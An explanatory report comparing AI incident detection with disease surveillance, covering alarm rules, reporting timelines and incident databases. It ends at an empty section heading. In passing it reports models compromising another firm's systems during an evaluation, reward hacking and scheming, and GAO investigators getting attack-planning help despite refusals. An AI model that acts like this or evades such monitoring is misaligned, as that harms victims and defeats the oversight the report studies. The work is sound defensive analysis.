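# Detecting dangerous AI incidents: reports after harm, warning indicators before it, and who does the watching

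## What an AI incident detection system has to catch

An AI incident detection system is the set of reports, monitors, tests and alarm rules used to find out when people are misusing an AI model, when a model has acted outside its limits, or when models have suddenly become much more capable. These are mostly frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. The companies that make them, called developers, test them before release, but testers can only look for failures they have thought of, and users and attackers later cause others.

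No organisation runs a detection system from end to end, and much of the difficulty of detection comes from evidence being scattered among different parties. The developer may hold records of what people typed, a cloud provider may hold records of what ran on its machines, and a victim knows only what happened to them. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) reviews existing rules and practices and concludes that no single actor can see every sign of harm.

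### Misuse, models outside their limits, and capability jumps

Misuse is a person's deliberate use of a model to cause harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), which grades the evidence for several kinds of risk, describes misuse incidents as numerous and growing rapidly, with strong evidence for cyberattacks and fraud. These incidents usually have a victim with a reason to complain.

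A model can also do things that nobody asked it to do. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, ran a security evaluation with too few safeguards to stop its models from compromising another AI company's systems. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) recounts that developers then quickly identified similar incidents at other firms, which those firms had not previously discovered or disclosed. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents of its own and began rolling out a process for reporting safety issues internally. Such incidents have no criminal to trace and may have no victim who notices them, so the evidence often sits in the developer's own logs until someone reads them.

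A capability jump is a rise in what models can do that is clearly larger than the earlier trend predicted. Unlike the other two, it happens before anything has gone wrong, so nobody has a complaint to make and it can only be found by measurement. It matters because it changes what a misuser, or a model outside its limits, could soon do. In June 2026, for example, researchers at the University of Toronto showed that publicly available AI models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. Whether a result like this is a jump depends on what people had reason to expect, so someone has to record that expectation beforehand.

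### From capability to report

A hypothetical case shows where evidence of misuse arises and who could see it. On 1 March a developer releases a general-purpose model that can help users break into computer networks. On 1 April a man who wants to extort money from a hospital opens an account. He starts asking the model for help on 10 April, gets into the hospital's network on 13 April, and locks its patient records on 20 April. The hospital's staff notice that morning and call the police on 22 April. On 10 June the police search the man's laptop and find his conversations with the model, and on 15 June they tell the developer.

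| Link in the chain | Who could see it | Time left before the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 March) | The developer, and any outside testers with access to the model | 50 days |
| Access (1 April) | The developer; a cloud provider, if the man reaches the model through one | 19 days |
| Attempt (from 10 April) | The developer, in the conversations; a cloud provider, if he rents machines; the hospital, if its security staff spot the intrusion | 10 days, shrinking to none |
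| Harm (20 April) | The hospital and its patients; soon the press | None for this hospital, some for the next one |
| Report (22 April for the attack, 10 June for the model's part in it) | The police, then the developer and perhaps the press | None for this hospital, less for the next one |

The earliest evidence leaves the most time to act but is the least specific. On 1 March, the developer can know that the model is able to help someone break into a hospital network, but the same ability helps the people who defend those networks. On 1 April, the developer also has the man's name and payment card. The first evidence that distinguishes him from other customers appears on 10 April, when little time is left.

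It may be shorter than ten days. In spring 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, ran covert tests in which its investigators sought help with attack plans from four widely used AI platforms. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that the investigators obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing, even though all four responded with safeguards, including refusals and account suspensions. GAO acknowledged that it ran too few trials for statistical significance or for comparing the platforms. The safeguards matter more for detection, because they gave developers a visible sign of trouble at the attempt stage. A refusal blocks one request, but it serves as a warning only if somebody counts refusals and investigates the accounts that receive many of them.

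The table also covers only the case where the man uses the developer's own service. If he downloads an openly published model and runs it on his own computer, the developer can't see the access or the attempt, and a cloud provider sees something only if he rents its machines instead. The hospital and the police are then the earliest witnesses. This is part of why Matias and Zhang argue for independent incident reporting. They add that by early 2026 people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of tools for AI agents, which are models that can act by themselves, for instance by browsing the web or controlling a computer.

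The hospital, at the far end of the chain, also lacks information. It knows on 20 April that someone has locked its records, but it cannot know that a model helped. If the police had never opened the laptop, the case would have gone into the crime figures as ordinary extortion.

The other two targets fit this chain only partly. When a model acts outside its limits, there is no customer to screen, and harm can follow the attempt within minutes. A capability jump occurs entirely at the first link, so a system that starts monitoring at the attempt will miss it.

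### Incident, near miss, hazard

An incident is an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction led to harm, or to a breach of the limits set for it. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. A hazard is any event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an incident, including near misses and weaknesses that nobody has yet exploited.

The bodies that collect AI incidents define them differently. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, counts an event as an incident only if it caused actual harm, and classes near misses as hazards (Perset and Aranda, 2024, *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*). The AI Incident Database, a public collection with volunteer submissions, counts any "alleged harm or near harm event" as an incident. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*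 (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) uses the separate term "issue" for an alleged harm that has yet to occur or be detected.

The difference affects what gets counted. Suppose the man gets into the hospital's network, but a technician removes him before he can lock anything or do other damage. This is a hazard in the OECD's terms, while the AI Incident Database could list it as an incident. If a laboratory test shows only that the model could help with such a break-in, that would be an issue for the database and probably still a hazard for the OECD. A model that leaves its test environment and damages nothing has caused an incident in the wider sense given above, because it has breached its limits, but it does not meet the OECD's definition. Two honest counts of the same year's incidents can therefore differ a good deal. Statutes add their own definitions, and *A pragmatic classification framework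 for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the resulting reporting duties as narrow and fragmented.

### Waiting for harm, or measuring danger

After-harm reporting is surveillance that learns of a problem when someone reports harm that has already happened. A hospital's call to the police is an example, and so is most of what a database gathers from the news. The OECD runs a monitor of the latter kind. According to OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, software sifts about 1,000 AI-related news events a day and keeps around ten as incidents or hazards. (The hazards among them are warnings of a sort, but only once a journalist has written about them.)

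Risk-indicator monitoring measures and scores signs of danger before harm occurs. These signs may be in how people use a model, such as a run of refused requests from one account, or in the model itself. The security company Gray Swan publishes a Frontier Hazard Tracker, which compares leading models on 17 criteria, including reward hacking, in which a model obtains a high score without doing the task it was given. Fakti's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives Gray Swan's reward-hacking figures for the models compared, which range from 0.8% to 62.8%. These figures alone do not establish that harm will follow, so anyone who wants to raise an alarm based on them needs separate evidence linking them to harm.

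Warning indicators are most needed where harm is rare and very large. Fraud happens often enough that investigators can learn from past cases. For catastrophic risks, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* finds that there is little real-world exposure and that evidence comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. A system that relied only on harm reports would have almost no evidence about these risks until the first catastrophe.

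Indicators can also miss incidents, because monitors are built to detect what their designers had in mind. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative-AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of production incidents. These incidents are faults in running services, so the figure applies only loosely to misuse. But it suggests that even operators with full access to their own systems depend on people to report problems.

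In practice the two designs overlap. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) lists the "level of risk materialization" as one of seven choices to make when designing a reporting system, and a scheme that accepts reports of near misses falls somewhere between the two designs.

In public health, the terms "indicator-based" and "event-based" surveillance separate structured from unstructured information, although they sound like the distinction here between warning indicators before harm and reports after it. The World Health Organization's guide *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014) defines indicator-based surveillance as the regular collection of structured data from known and mostly health-based sources. Event-based surveillance is the organised collection of mainly unstructured, ad hoc information, including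 press stories and rumours. Indicator-based data come largely from clinics and hospitals, so they typically record people who are already ill. Unstructured reports can come earlier. For example, *Overview of Event-Based Surveillance*, a training module from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, includes sudden deaths of poultry among its signals.

In public-health terms, a monthly count of confirmed AI-assisted frauds would be indicator-based, even though it covers only harm that has already happened. An engineer's tip that a model has been probing the boundaries of its test environment would be event-based, and could arrive before any harm.

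### How well a system detects

Five measures describe how well either design works. Suppose a developer has one million accounts, 100 of which belong to people planning serious harm. Its monitor flags 90 of those 100 and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless accounts. The earlier hospital case illustrates the two lags.

- Sensitivity is the share of real events that a system catches: here 90 out of 100, or 90%.
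- The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of alarms that turn out to be real: 90 out of 10,089, or about 0.9%.
- Detection lag is the time from an event to its discovery: seven days, from the intrusion on 13 April to the morning of 20 April.
- Notification lag is the time from discovery to telling those affected or the authorities: two days, from 20 April to the call to the police.

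Because plotters are rare, even an accurate monitor can raise mostly false alarms. If 100 of a million customers are plotters, a monitor that catches 90 of them and wrongly flags 1% of innocent customers will be wrong in more than 99% of its alarms. Lowering the threshold makes this worse. If the monitor caught 99 of the plotters but its false positive rate rose to 5%, it would raise 49,995 false alarms, and its positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are correct) would fall to about 0.2%. CDC guidelines on evaluating surveillance systems warn of the same tradeoff and note that frequent false reports misdirect investigators.

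Sensitivity is also much harder to measure than positive predictive value. A developer can find out what share of its alarms is real by investigating them, but to find out what share of real events it caught, it also needs to know about the events it missed. For this, the CDC guidelines call for data that usually come from outside the system. The example assumes there are 100 plotters, but nobody knows the number for a real AI service.

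According to the guidelines, a system with low sensitivity can still track a trend if its sensitivity stays fairly constant. Heightened awareness can change that sensitivity. When AI companies searched their records after the summer of 2026 and found older incidents, the number of known incidents rose without any new ones occurring. This probably explains some of the increase in disclosures that autumn.

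A detection lag needs a stated starting point. The hospital found the intrusion after seven days, but the misuse of the model began on 10 April and came to light on 10 June, a detection lag of 61 days. The developer heard of it five days later. *Framework for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems for Early Detection of Outbreaks* (Buehler, Hopkins and colleagues) divides the timeline of a disease outbreak, from exposure to the start of a public health intervention, into steps so that evaluators can see how long each step takes and compare data sources.

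The faster a harm spreads, the sooner a detection system has to catch it. The CDC guidelines cite a study of shigellosis, an intestinal infection, in which health officials typically learned of a case 11 days after the first symptoms. In that time, a patient can infect others, who can then infect more people.

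## How infectious-disease early warning works, and where it has failed

Public health officials have worked on detection for far longer than anyone has tracked AI incidents. They have set deadlines, written decision rules and alarm formulas, and recorded how often these fail. Most of their systems detect a disease only after somebody falls ill, so a report comes too late to protect the first patient from harm but can still warn the people whom that patient might infect. The warning is possible because infections spread in steps and the next case usually resembles the last.

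### From a sick patient to a signal

The oldest channel is the statutory case report. The law lists certain diseases, and a doctor or laboratory that finds one must tell the health authorities within a set time. In Thailand the limit is three hours for 13 dangerous diseases, including plague and Ebola, and seven days for another 57 (Watakulsin, Jitpeera and colleagues, 2026, *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response*). These reports are fairly specific, because they usually follow a diagnosis. But a new disease won't be on the list, and even for a listed one, the patient has to seek care, the doctor has to suspect the right disease, and a laboratory often has to confirm it.

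In syndromic surveillance, officials count symptoms, or things people do when they feel ill, such as emergency visits for fever, without waiting for diagnoses. Yang, Shan and colleagues note in *AI Agents and Epidemic Intelligence on Respiratory Infectious Diseases* that cough medicine sales, web searches about fever and traces of virus in wastewater have all risen days or weeks before a surge in clinic visits. They cite a study in which symptom reports on Twitter preceded official data by about 7.6 days. These signals come earlier than diagnoses but are more ambiguous, since a pharmacy discount can also raise cough medicine sales.

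News and rumours are the third source. ProMED, which began in 1994, is a reporting service whose expert moderators post and comment on accounts from readers and the press. The Canadian government's Global Public Health Intelligence Network (GPHIN) uses software to gather news in several languages and analysts to sift the results. In late November 2002, GPHIN picked up Chinese reports of a respiratory illness in Guangdong, more than two months before China told the World Health Organization (WHO) about what became known as SARS. HealthMap, built at Boston Children's Hospital, automatically collects outbreak reports from the web.

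A newer service, the Biothreats Emergence, Analysis, and Communications Network (BEACON), adds a language model to this work. As Boston University describes its own system, BEACON takes in HealthMap's data and direct submissions from health experts. The model sifts this material, proposes a threat level and drafts a summary. Human analysts choose which reports to investigate, and specialists edit the text before it is published.

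None of these sources covers a population evenly, but this may help with detection. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Forecasting, Surveillance, and Early Warning* (2026), Harvard epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch argued that a system meant to find new threats should oversample the places where they are most likely. Measuring how common a disease is requires a representative sample, so one set of data will rarely serve both purposes well.

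### An alarm rule for weekly counts

Once officials have counts, they need a rule for deciding when a rise is worth investigating. Suppose a district averages 10 pneumonia cases a week, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much ordinary weeks vary) of 3. A simple rule is to raise an alarm when a single week's count is more than three standard deviations above the mean, which here is above 19. This rule detects sudden jumps but can miss a gradual increase.

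The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, adds up the excess from week to week:

S_t = max(0, S_(t-1) + (x_t - mean)/sd - k)

Here x_t is the count in week t, and S_t is a running total that starts at zero. The allowance k comes off every week so that small random excesses do not pile up. Taking the maximum with zero keeps a run of quiet weeks from building up a credit that would hide a later rise. The alarm sounds when S_t exceeds a threshold h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, four rising weeks give:

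| Week | Count | Standard deviations above the mean | After subtracting k | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 15 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 16 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 2.83 |
| 4 | 17 | 2.33 | 1.83 | 4.67 |

The alarm comes in week four, although no single week passed 19.

The extra sensitivity also brings more false alarms. If ordinary weekly counts are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, this CUSUM raises a false alarm about once every six and a half years, compared with once every 14 years for the simple rule. One district could tolerate that rate. But an agency that ran the same CUSUM on 1,000 combinations of disease and district should expect about three false alarms a week, and probably more, because real counts also vary with seasons, holidays and reporting backlogs.

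At national scale this can make the alarms useless. *An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a research group at Carnegie Mellon University that monitors up to five million data points a day. When the group tried threshold alarms, it got tens of thousands of alerts daily. Its reviewers gave up on them and went back to inspecting the data by hand, guided partly by the news. They also couldn't tell whether few alerts meant a calm day or badly set thresholds. The group then switched to ranking data points by how far they departed from expectation, so that reviewers could start at the top and stop when the items were no longer interesting. It reports a 54-fold gain in reviewing speed. The system's own builders ran this small evaluation, with three data reviewers, but the arithmetic above makes the failure of the threshold alarms easy to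 believe.

An agency can also raise its thresholds until the number of alerts is manageable. Yang and colleagues warn that traditional systems often do this and may miss real events as a result.

### Verification, risk assessment and alert

Someone still has to verify a signal, for example by phoning the hospital, asking whether two clinics have reported the same patients, and sending samples to a laboratory. In China, an automated system raises alarms from statutory case reports, and local staff then verify and investigate the alarms (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *EpiGuard*).

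The next step is to assess how severe the disease is, how far it may spread, and whether local services can contain it. EpiGuard, an AI platform, automates part of this judgement. When it has enough past data, it rates a disease "critical" if the latest count falls in the top tenth of historical values or if the forecast exceeds the historical maximum. It rates a disease at least "watch" if the latest count reaches the historical median or the forecast points upward. So even a disease whose numbers stay stable would be rated critical about one week in ten, and watch or worse at least half the time. These ratings can help an official decide what to read first, but they are far too common to justify emergency measures.

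Severity is often the hardest part to assess. Lipsitch pointed out that pandemic plans tend to depend on a disease's severity, which may remain unknown for months. Early studies of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic left great uncertainty about what share of patients would die.

The last step is to alert people who can act. An international agreement governs who must send alerts between countries and when.

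### The four questions of the International Health Regulations

The International Health Regulations bind nearly every country. WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024) contains the current text, which has applied to most of those countries since 19 September 2025. Governments use the flowchart in Annex 2, called the "decision instrument", to determine whether they must notify WHO of an event.

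According to WHO's *IHR brief 2*, a government must always notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox, polio caused by wild-type virus, human influenza of a new subtype, or SARS, without working through the questions first. For a second group of diseases, including cholera, pneumonic plague, yellow fever and Ebola, it must always work through the questions but may find that it has nothing to notify. The same applies to any other event of potential international concern, even if the cause is unknown. The 2024 amendments specifically name clusters of severe acute respiratory disease of unknown or novel cause, which an earlier version of the annex, *Decision instrument for the assessment and notification of events*, does not mention.

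The questions are:

1. Is the public health impact of the event serious?
2. Is the event unusual or unexpected?
3. Is there a significant risk of international spread?
4. Is there a significant risk of international travel or trade restrictions?

A government that answers yes to two of the questions must notify WHO. This threshold is easy to meet. Under the annex's guidance, an event can have a serious impact even if few or no people have yet fallen ill, and an inquiry from foreign officials or the international press is enough for a yes to the fourth question. The Regulations also define an event to include "an occurrence that creates a potential for disease". On paper, then, a government can, and sometimes must, report danger before harm occurs.

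Local and regional officials must pass urgent reports upward immediately. National officials then have up to 48 hours to assess a report, and 24 hours after that assessment to notify WHO. A report that reaches the capital on Monday morning should reach WHO by Thursday morning. No deadline can limit how long it takes a local doctor to notice a problem in the first place.

The Regulations also provide for governments that stay silent. WHO may use reports from other sources, such as the press, and must then ask the government concerned to verify them. The government has 24 hours to send a first reply and whatever information it has. If it refuses WHO's offer to collaborate and the risk is large enough, WHO "should" (previously "may") share what it knows with other countries.

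WHO generally does not share a government's notification with other countries until certain conditions hold, such as confirmed international spread or a formal declaration of an emergency. A government therefore risks less by reporting early, but a neighbouring country may learn of the danger later than it could have. WHO cannot fine a government that breaks these rules.

### Seven days, one day, seven days

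Countries can measure their speed against the 7-1-7 target, which is to detect an outbreak within seven days of its emergence, notify the responsible health authority within one day of detection, and complete the early response within seven days of notification.

The definitions matter a good deal. Bochner, Makumbi and colleagues (2023), in *Implementation of the 7-1-7 target for detection, notification, and response*, count emergence from the first patient's symptoms if the disease is new to the area, and from a set rise above the usual number of cases if it is not. Detection is the date when any source first records the event. The early response consists of seven actions:

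- starting an investigation
- analysing the spread and the risk
- confirming the cause in a laboratory
- beginning treatment and infection control in health facilities
- beginning countermeasures in the community
- informing the public
- setting up coordination

Devpolicy's *Stronger outbreak responses in the Pacific start with locally embedded knowledge* reports that a 2025 whooping cough outbreak in Vanuatu's Tafea province was detected 26 days after it emerged. Notification took one day, and completing the key early actions took 24. The province met the notification target but missed the other two by wide margins.

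Few outbreaks meet all three:

| | Detected in time | Notified in time | Responded in time | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, Ethiopia, Liberia, Nigeria and Uganda, 2018–22 (41 events; Bochner and colleagues) | 54% | 71% | 49% | 27% |
| Thailand, January 2024 to June 2025 (1,435 events; Watakulsin and colleagues) | 85% | 73% | 83% | 50% |

The two rows can't be used to rank countries, because the five governments in the first row picked events that represented the risks they face, while Thailand assessed every communicable-disease event that met its national criteria. Both rows leave out outbreaks that nobody detected, so they overstate how well detection works. They do show how delays combine. In Thailand, each stage succeeded roughly three-quarters of the time or better, but only half of the events got through all three.

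For Thailand's dangerous diseases, the ones with the three-hour legal deadline, officials notified 95% of events in time and responded to 99% in time. They detected only 71% in time, a lower share than for events in general. These diseases get extra attention for other reasons, so the law may not be the only reason for the quick notifications. But the pattern makes sense, because a legal deadline can speed up reporting only after a doctor has recognised the disease, and a doctor may mistake Ebola for malaria.

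Bochner and colleagues found the same problem when they asked officials what had caused delays. Of the 41 obstacles to detection that officials named, the most common, with 12 mentions, was that health workers did not know or suspect the disease. Familiarity with a disease seems to help, since 60% of cholera events in Zambia met the full target, compared with 33% for mpox and unfamiliar hazards, according to the 7-1-7 Alliance's *How 7-1-7 adoption is shaping outbreak performance in five countries* (2026). The Zambian study covered only 35 outbreaks, however.

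None of the hotel outbreaks in Thailand met the target. This could be because hotels have a business reason to keep outbreaks quiet, or because guests go home before they fall ill.

The main delay can also come after detection. For outbreaks of vaccine-preventable diseases, the 7-1-7 Alliance's *7-1-7 data insights* reports rates of 73% for timely detection, 78% for timely notification, and only 39% for timely response.

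### Wuhan, December 2019

According to China's official account, the first known COVID-19 patient fell ill on 8 December 2019. On 27 December, Zhang Jixian, a doctor at a Wuhan hospital, reported an unusual pneumonia to her managers, and the hospital told district health officials. By the 7-1-7 definitions, detection took about 19 days, against a target of seven, and the first notification took less than one day.

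The channel China had built for this purpose did much worse. After SARS, the government created an online system for hospitals to report infectious diseases, including pneumonia of unknown cause, directly to Beijing. The New York Times reported in March 2020 that Wuhan's hospitals had deferred to local officials, who kept early cases out of the system. National health authorities learned of the outbreak on 30 December, when somebody leaked two internal notices from the city's health commission online.

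The rumour scanners ProMED and HealthMap both picked up that leak, and ProMED posted a request for information the same day. On 31 December WHO staff found the ProMED post and a public statement by the Wuhan commission, which reported 27 patients, seven of them in serious condition. China had not sent a notification. The rules in force in 2019 already called for one, even without the wording that governments added in 2024, because the answer to the first two questions in Annex 2 is yes for a cluster of serious illness with an unknown cause. WHO asked China for verification on 1 January and received details of 44 cases on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit had passed.

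On that day police in Wuhan reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, for spreading rumours after he had warned colleagues about the illness in a private chat. Canada's Auditor General found in 2021 that GPHIN had included the outbreak in its daily reports to officials but had never issued an alert.

The rumour scanners gained only about a day over the commission's own public statement, and only because of a leak, though people often tell this story as a victory for scanning. The longer delays came before and after. Nineteen days passed before anyone recorded the cluster. After the news was out, another 23 days passed before the authorities closed off Wuhan on 23 January, and 30 before WHO declared an international emergency. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, which reviewed these events at the request of WHO's member states, concluded that WHO could have made the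 declaration by 22 January, and that many governments then waited through February to see what would happen. Yang and colleagues similarly conclude that faster analysis of outbreaks in general cannot make up for bureaucratic friction and a lack of political will.

### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google began estimating influenza levels in the United States from people's searches. Its figures were about a day old, while the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) needed a week or two to collect reports from doctors. Google's engineers had compared some 50 million search terms with the CDC's past data and kept the 45 that fitted best.

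Google Flu Trends underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and Google revised the model. *The Parable of Google Flu* (2014), by David Lazer and colleagues, found that the revised model's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. Early in 2013, it estimated the share of doctor visits for flu-like illness at more than double the CDC's figure. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

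Lazer and colleagues offer two explanations. First, with 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, some terms will fit by chance. The engineers had to weed out searches about high-school basketball, whose season coincides with the flu's. Second, Google kept changing its search engine. When it started suggesting related searches, for example, people may have looked up flu more often even though no more of them were ill. Frightening news coverage could have had the same effect.

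A forecast made from CDC's own data, even when those data were three weeks old, was more accurate than Google's estimate. Combining the two was more accurate still, so the search data did add some information. The case is relevant to anyone who would replace after-harm reports with risk indicators, because people could tell only from the slower counts of actual patients that Google's faster estimates had drifted too high.

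### Countries that reported promptly and paid for it

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, later named Omicron. The next day the United Kingdom announced a suspension of flights from South Africa and several of its neighbours, and dozens of countries followed within days. South Africa's foreign ministry said this amounted to punishing the country for its skill in genetic sequencing. Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken in the Netherlands on 19 and 23 November, which showed that the variant had already reached Europe before South Africa reported it.

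Mexico had a similar experience in 2009. After it reported the new H1N1 influenza, several governments suspended flights and some banned Mexican pork, although people do not catch the virus from pork.

The Regulations try to prevent this. Governments that go further than WHO recommends must give scientific reasons, and WHO may ask them to reconsider, but it can't force them to. The fourth question in Annex 2 also makes the likelihood of travel bans a reason to notify WHO, which doesn't help a hesitant health minister much.

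It is hard to say how much reporting this deters, because nobody can count the notifications that governments decided not to send. But governments clearly have an incentive to hold back, because reporting early brings certain losses and an uncertain benefit, most of which goes to other countries. The travel bans may still have been defensible, since a government that is unsure about a new variant has some reason to try to delay its arrival. Compensating the reporting country would allow other governments to impose bans without discouraging early reports, but the Regulations do not provide for any compensation.

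### How far the comparison with AI holds

Several of these problems apply to AI almost unchanged. Detection takes time because the first witnesses don't recognise what they see. The hospital in the earlier example had no way of knowing that a model had helped its attacker. Many cases also go unreported, and the statistical methods epidemiologists use to allow for missing cases may be worth trying on AI incident data. Those who report incidents also get punished. A developer that searches its records and publishes what it finds will look worse than a rival that never searched, just as South Africa looked more dangerous than countries that did less sequencing.

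Unlike pathogens, people who misuse AI adapt to surveillance on purpose. Pathogens can escape detection too. In 2006 Swedish researchers discovered a strain of chlamydia that had lost the piece of DNA targeted by two widely used tests, and it had been spreading unnoticed in the counties that relied on them. But that escape took a chance mutation and many infections. A fraudster whose account has been closed can rephrase his requests the same afternoon, split them between accounts, or move to a model that nobody monitors. A filter's past sensitivity is therefore a poor guide to its future performance, and a developer that publishes exactly what its filter flags loses some of its protection. Public health has no such reason for secrecy, so Annex 2 can list its criteria openly.

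Another difference is that an AI developer may itself be the source of the danger, though a government reporting an outbreak on its own territory also has a conflict of interest, as Wuhan showed. In public health, the damage from that conflict is limited because other people can see the patients. Doctors talk, relatives post messages, travellers carry the disease abroad, and WHO can take any of this to the government and demand an answer. If a model breaks out of a developer's test environment and harms no one outside, a service like ProMED has nothing to find unless an employee speaks up. Independent rumour channels are worth having for AI, but they will detect misuse with visible victims much better than failures inside a company.

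Timing also differs. An outbreak that starts with one case and doubles every three days reaches about five cases by day seven and 32 by day fifteen, when a country that meets the 7-1-7 target has completed its early response. The target works because the outbreak is still small at that point. When a developer releases a model with a dangerous new ability, every customer has access on the first day. Harm may still build up gradually, like contagion, as people discover what the model can do and share ways around its safeguards. But a small incident won't necessarily give warning of a larger one, so preventing harm depends more on checks before release than it does in public health. A developer has one advantage over a health ministry, because it can switch off a model that runs on its own servers for everyone at once, but it can't do that with a model that people have already downloaded.

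The last difference affects the alarm formula, because CUSUM needs a mean and a standard deviation from a period when nothing was wrong. Health officials often have years of such data. Suppose the true mean has crept up from 10 to 13 because a service has gained users, with no increase in danger. An average week now adds (13 - 10)/3 - 0.5 = 0.5 to the running total, and the alarm sounds in the ninth week. The number of people using AI models and the range of things they do with them can change faster than that. A developer could correct for growth in users by counting suspicious requests per million conversations. But a new model also changes what people ask for, and a new filter changes what counts as suspicious, much as Google's own updates shifted the searches behind its flu estimates. After each change, the developer would have to re-estimate the mean and standard deviation from a few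 weeks of data that might already contain the misuse it wants to detect.

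## Incident databases: what reports after harm can and cannot show

Most public information about AI incidents comes from three databases that collect accounts of harm after it happens. They are more like ProMED, the rumour service that picked up the Wuhan leak, than a register of diagnosed cases. Some laws now require developers to report certain incidents to governments but generally don't require anyone to publish the reports, so the databases rely mainly on the press.

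### How the databases gather cases

Volunteers send reports, mostly news articles, to the AI Incident Database. Most submit articles they happen to read, though some set up keyword alerts or search in other languages. Human editors check the submissions and group those about the same event. By the first half of 2026, the database had received 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from just 123 named contributors, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. It then held 1,460 incidents.

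People also choose the entries in the AIAAIC Repository, whose initials stand for AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies. The OECD's monitor is mostly automatic. The OECD describes these steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor takes the events tagged with AI topics.
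2. A small language model reads each event's summary and discards those that seem irrelevant. A larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models then classify each article in the event from its own text, and the most common label wins. If two of an incident's three articles look like hazards, the event becomes a hazard.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the type of harm, its severity and the country, using three articles from different outlets.
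5. Software finds the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model decides whether the new event belongs with any of them.

The OECD does not independently verify the articles. It has used its current method since November 2024 and is reprocessing older entries, which came from a different method. Until it finishes, any trend line that spans November 2024 partly reflects the change.

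The monitor adds articles to an event for four days. Lawsuits and investigations often follow months after a harm, so coverage of them is likely to become a separate entry. For example, *A pragmatic classification framework* searched the monitor for 2025 cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. It found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases remained after it removed duplicates and general articles about the problem.

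*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged all three databases and screened out hazards, leaving 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 appeared only in the OECD monitor. Some duplicates probably remain, because the merging rules kept two records separate when it was unclear whether they described the same incident.

News reports also reveal little about why a system failed. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that the databases contain only what somebody has published or volunteered. An investigator trying to learn what a model was doing before it caused harm usually needs the developer's logs.

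### Why a count is not a risk

A harm enters a database only if somebody notices it, recognises that AI played a part, keeps a record, and passes that record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the event has to fit its definition of an incident. If each of these six stages let through 70% of cases, only about 12% would enter the database. The hospital attack described earlier nearly dropped out at the second stage, where somebody has to recognise AI's part.

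Sudden, shocking harms to English-speaking people are the most likely to reach an incident database. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, notes that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone could report. Technical incidents in which nobody dies are also less newsworthy. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) makes this point about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its users did not give it. The companies involved fill few of these gaps. They reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that Allmendinger and colleagues could match to companies' US securities filings.

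The share of harms that reach a database also changes over time. Public interest in AI brings in more reports, while familiarity makes each new failure less interesting to journalists. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), which uses incident counts to study insurance for AI agents, describes both effects and suggests that under-reporting is the much larger one.

A database count is therefore a product of three numbers:

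recorded incidents = uses × harms per use × share of harms recorded

The chatbot example shows how much these can differ. *A pragmatic classification framework* estimates how many conversations about suicide or self-harm US users had with chatbots, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged or failed to discourage the user. The last row of this table is calculated by division.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
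|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Share with a harmful response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |
| Entries per million harmful conversations | 0.8 | 3 | × 3.6 |

By these estimates, the danger per conversation fell by almost half while database entries rose sixfold. Entries rose because people talked to chatbots about self-harm more often, which increased total harm, and because a larger share of that harm reached the database.

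The estimates are rough because they extend OpenAI's published figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot, and because some database entries describe a general pattern rather than a single conversation. The framework's uncertainty calculation gives a 59% probability that use rose while harm per use fell, and about 10% that both rose, with the rest undecided. But even if the estimates were far off, the number of entries would still be a poor guide to how dangerous a conversation was.

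### Six phases and three corrections

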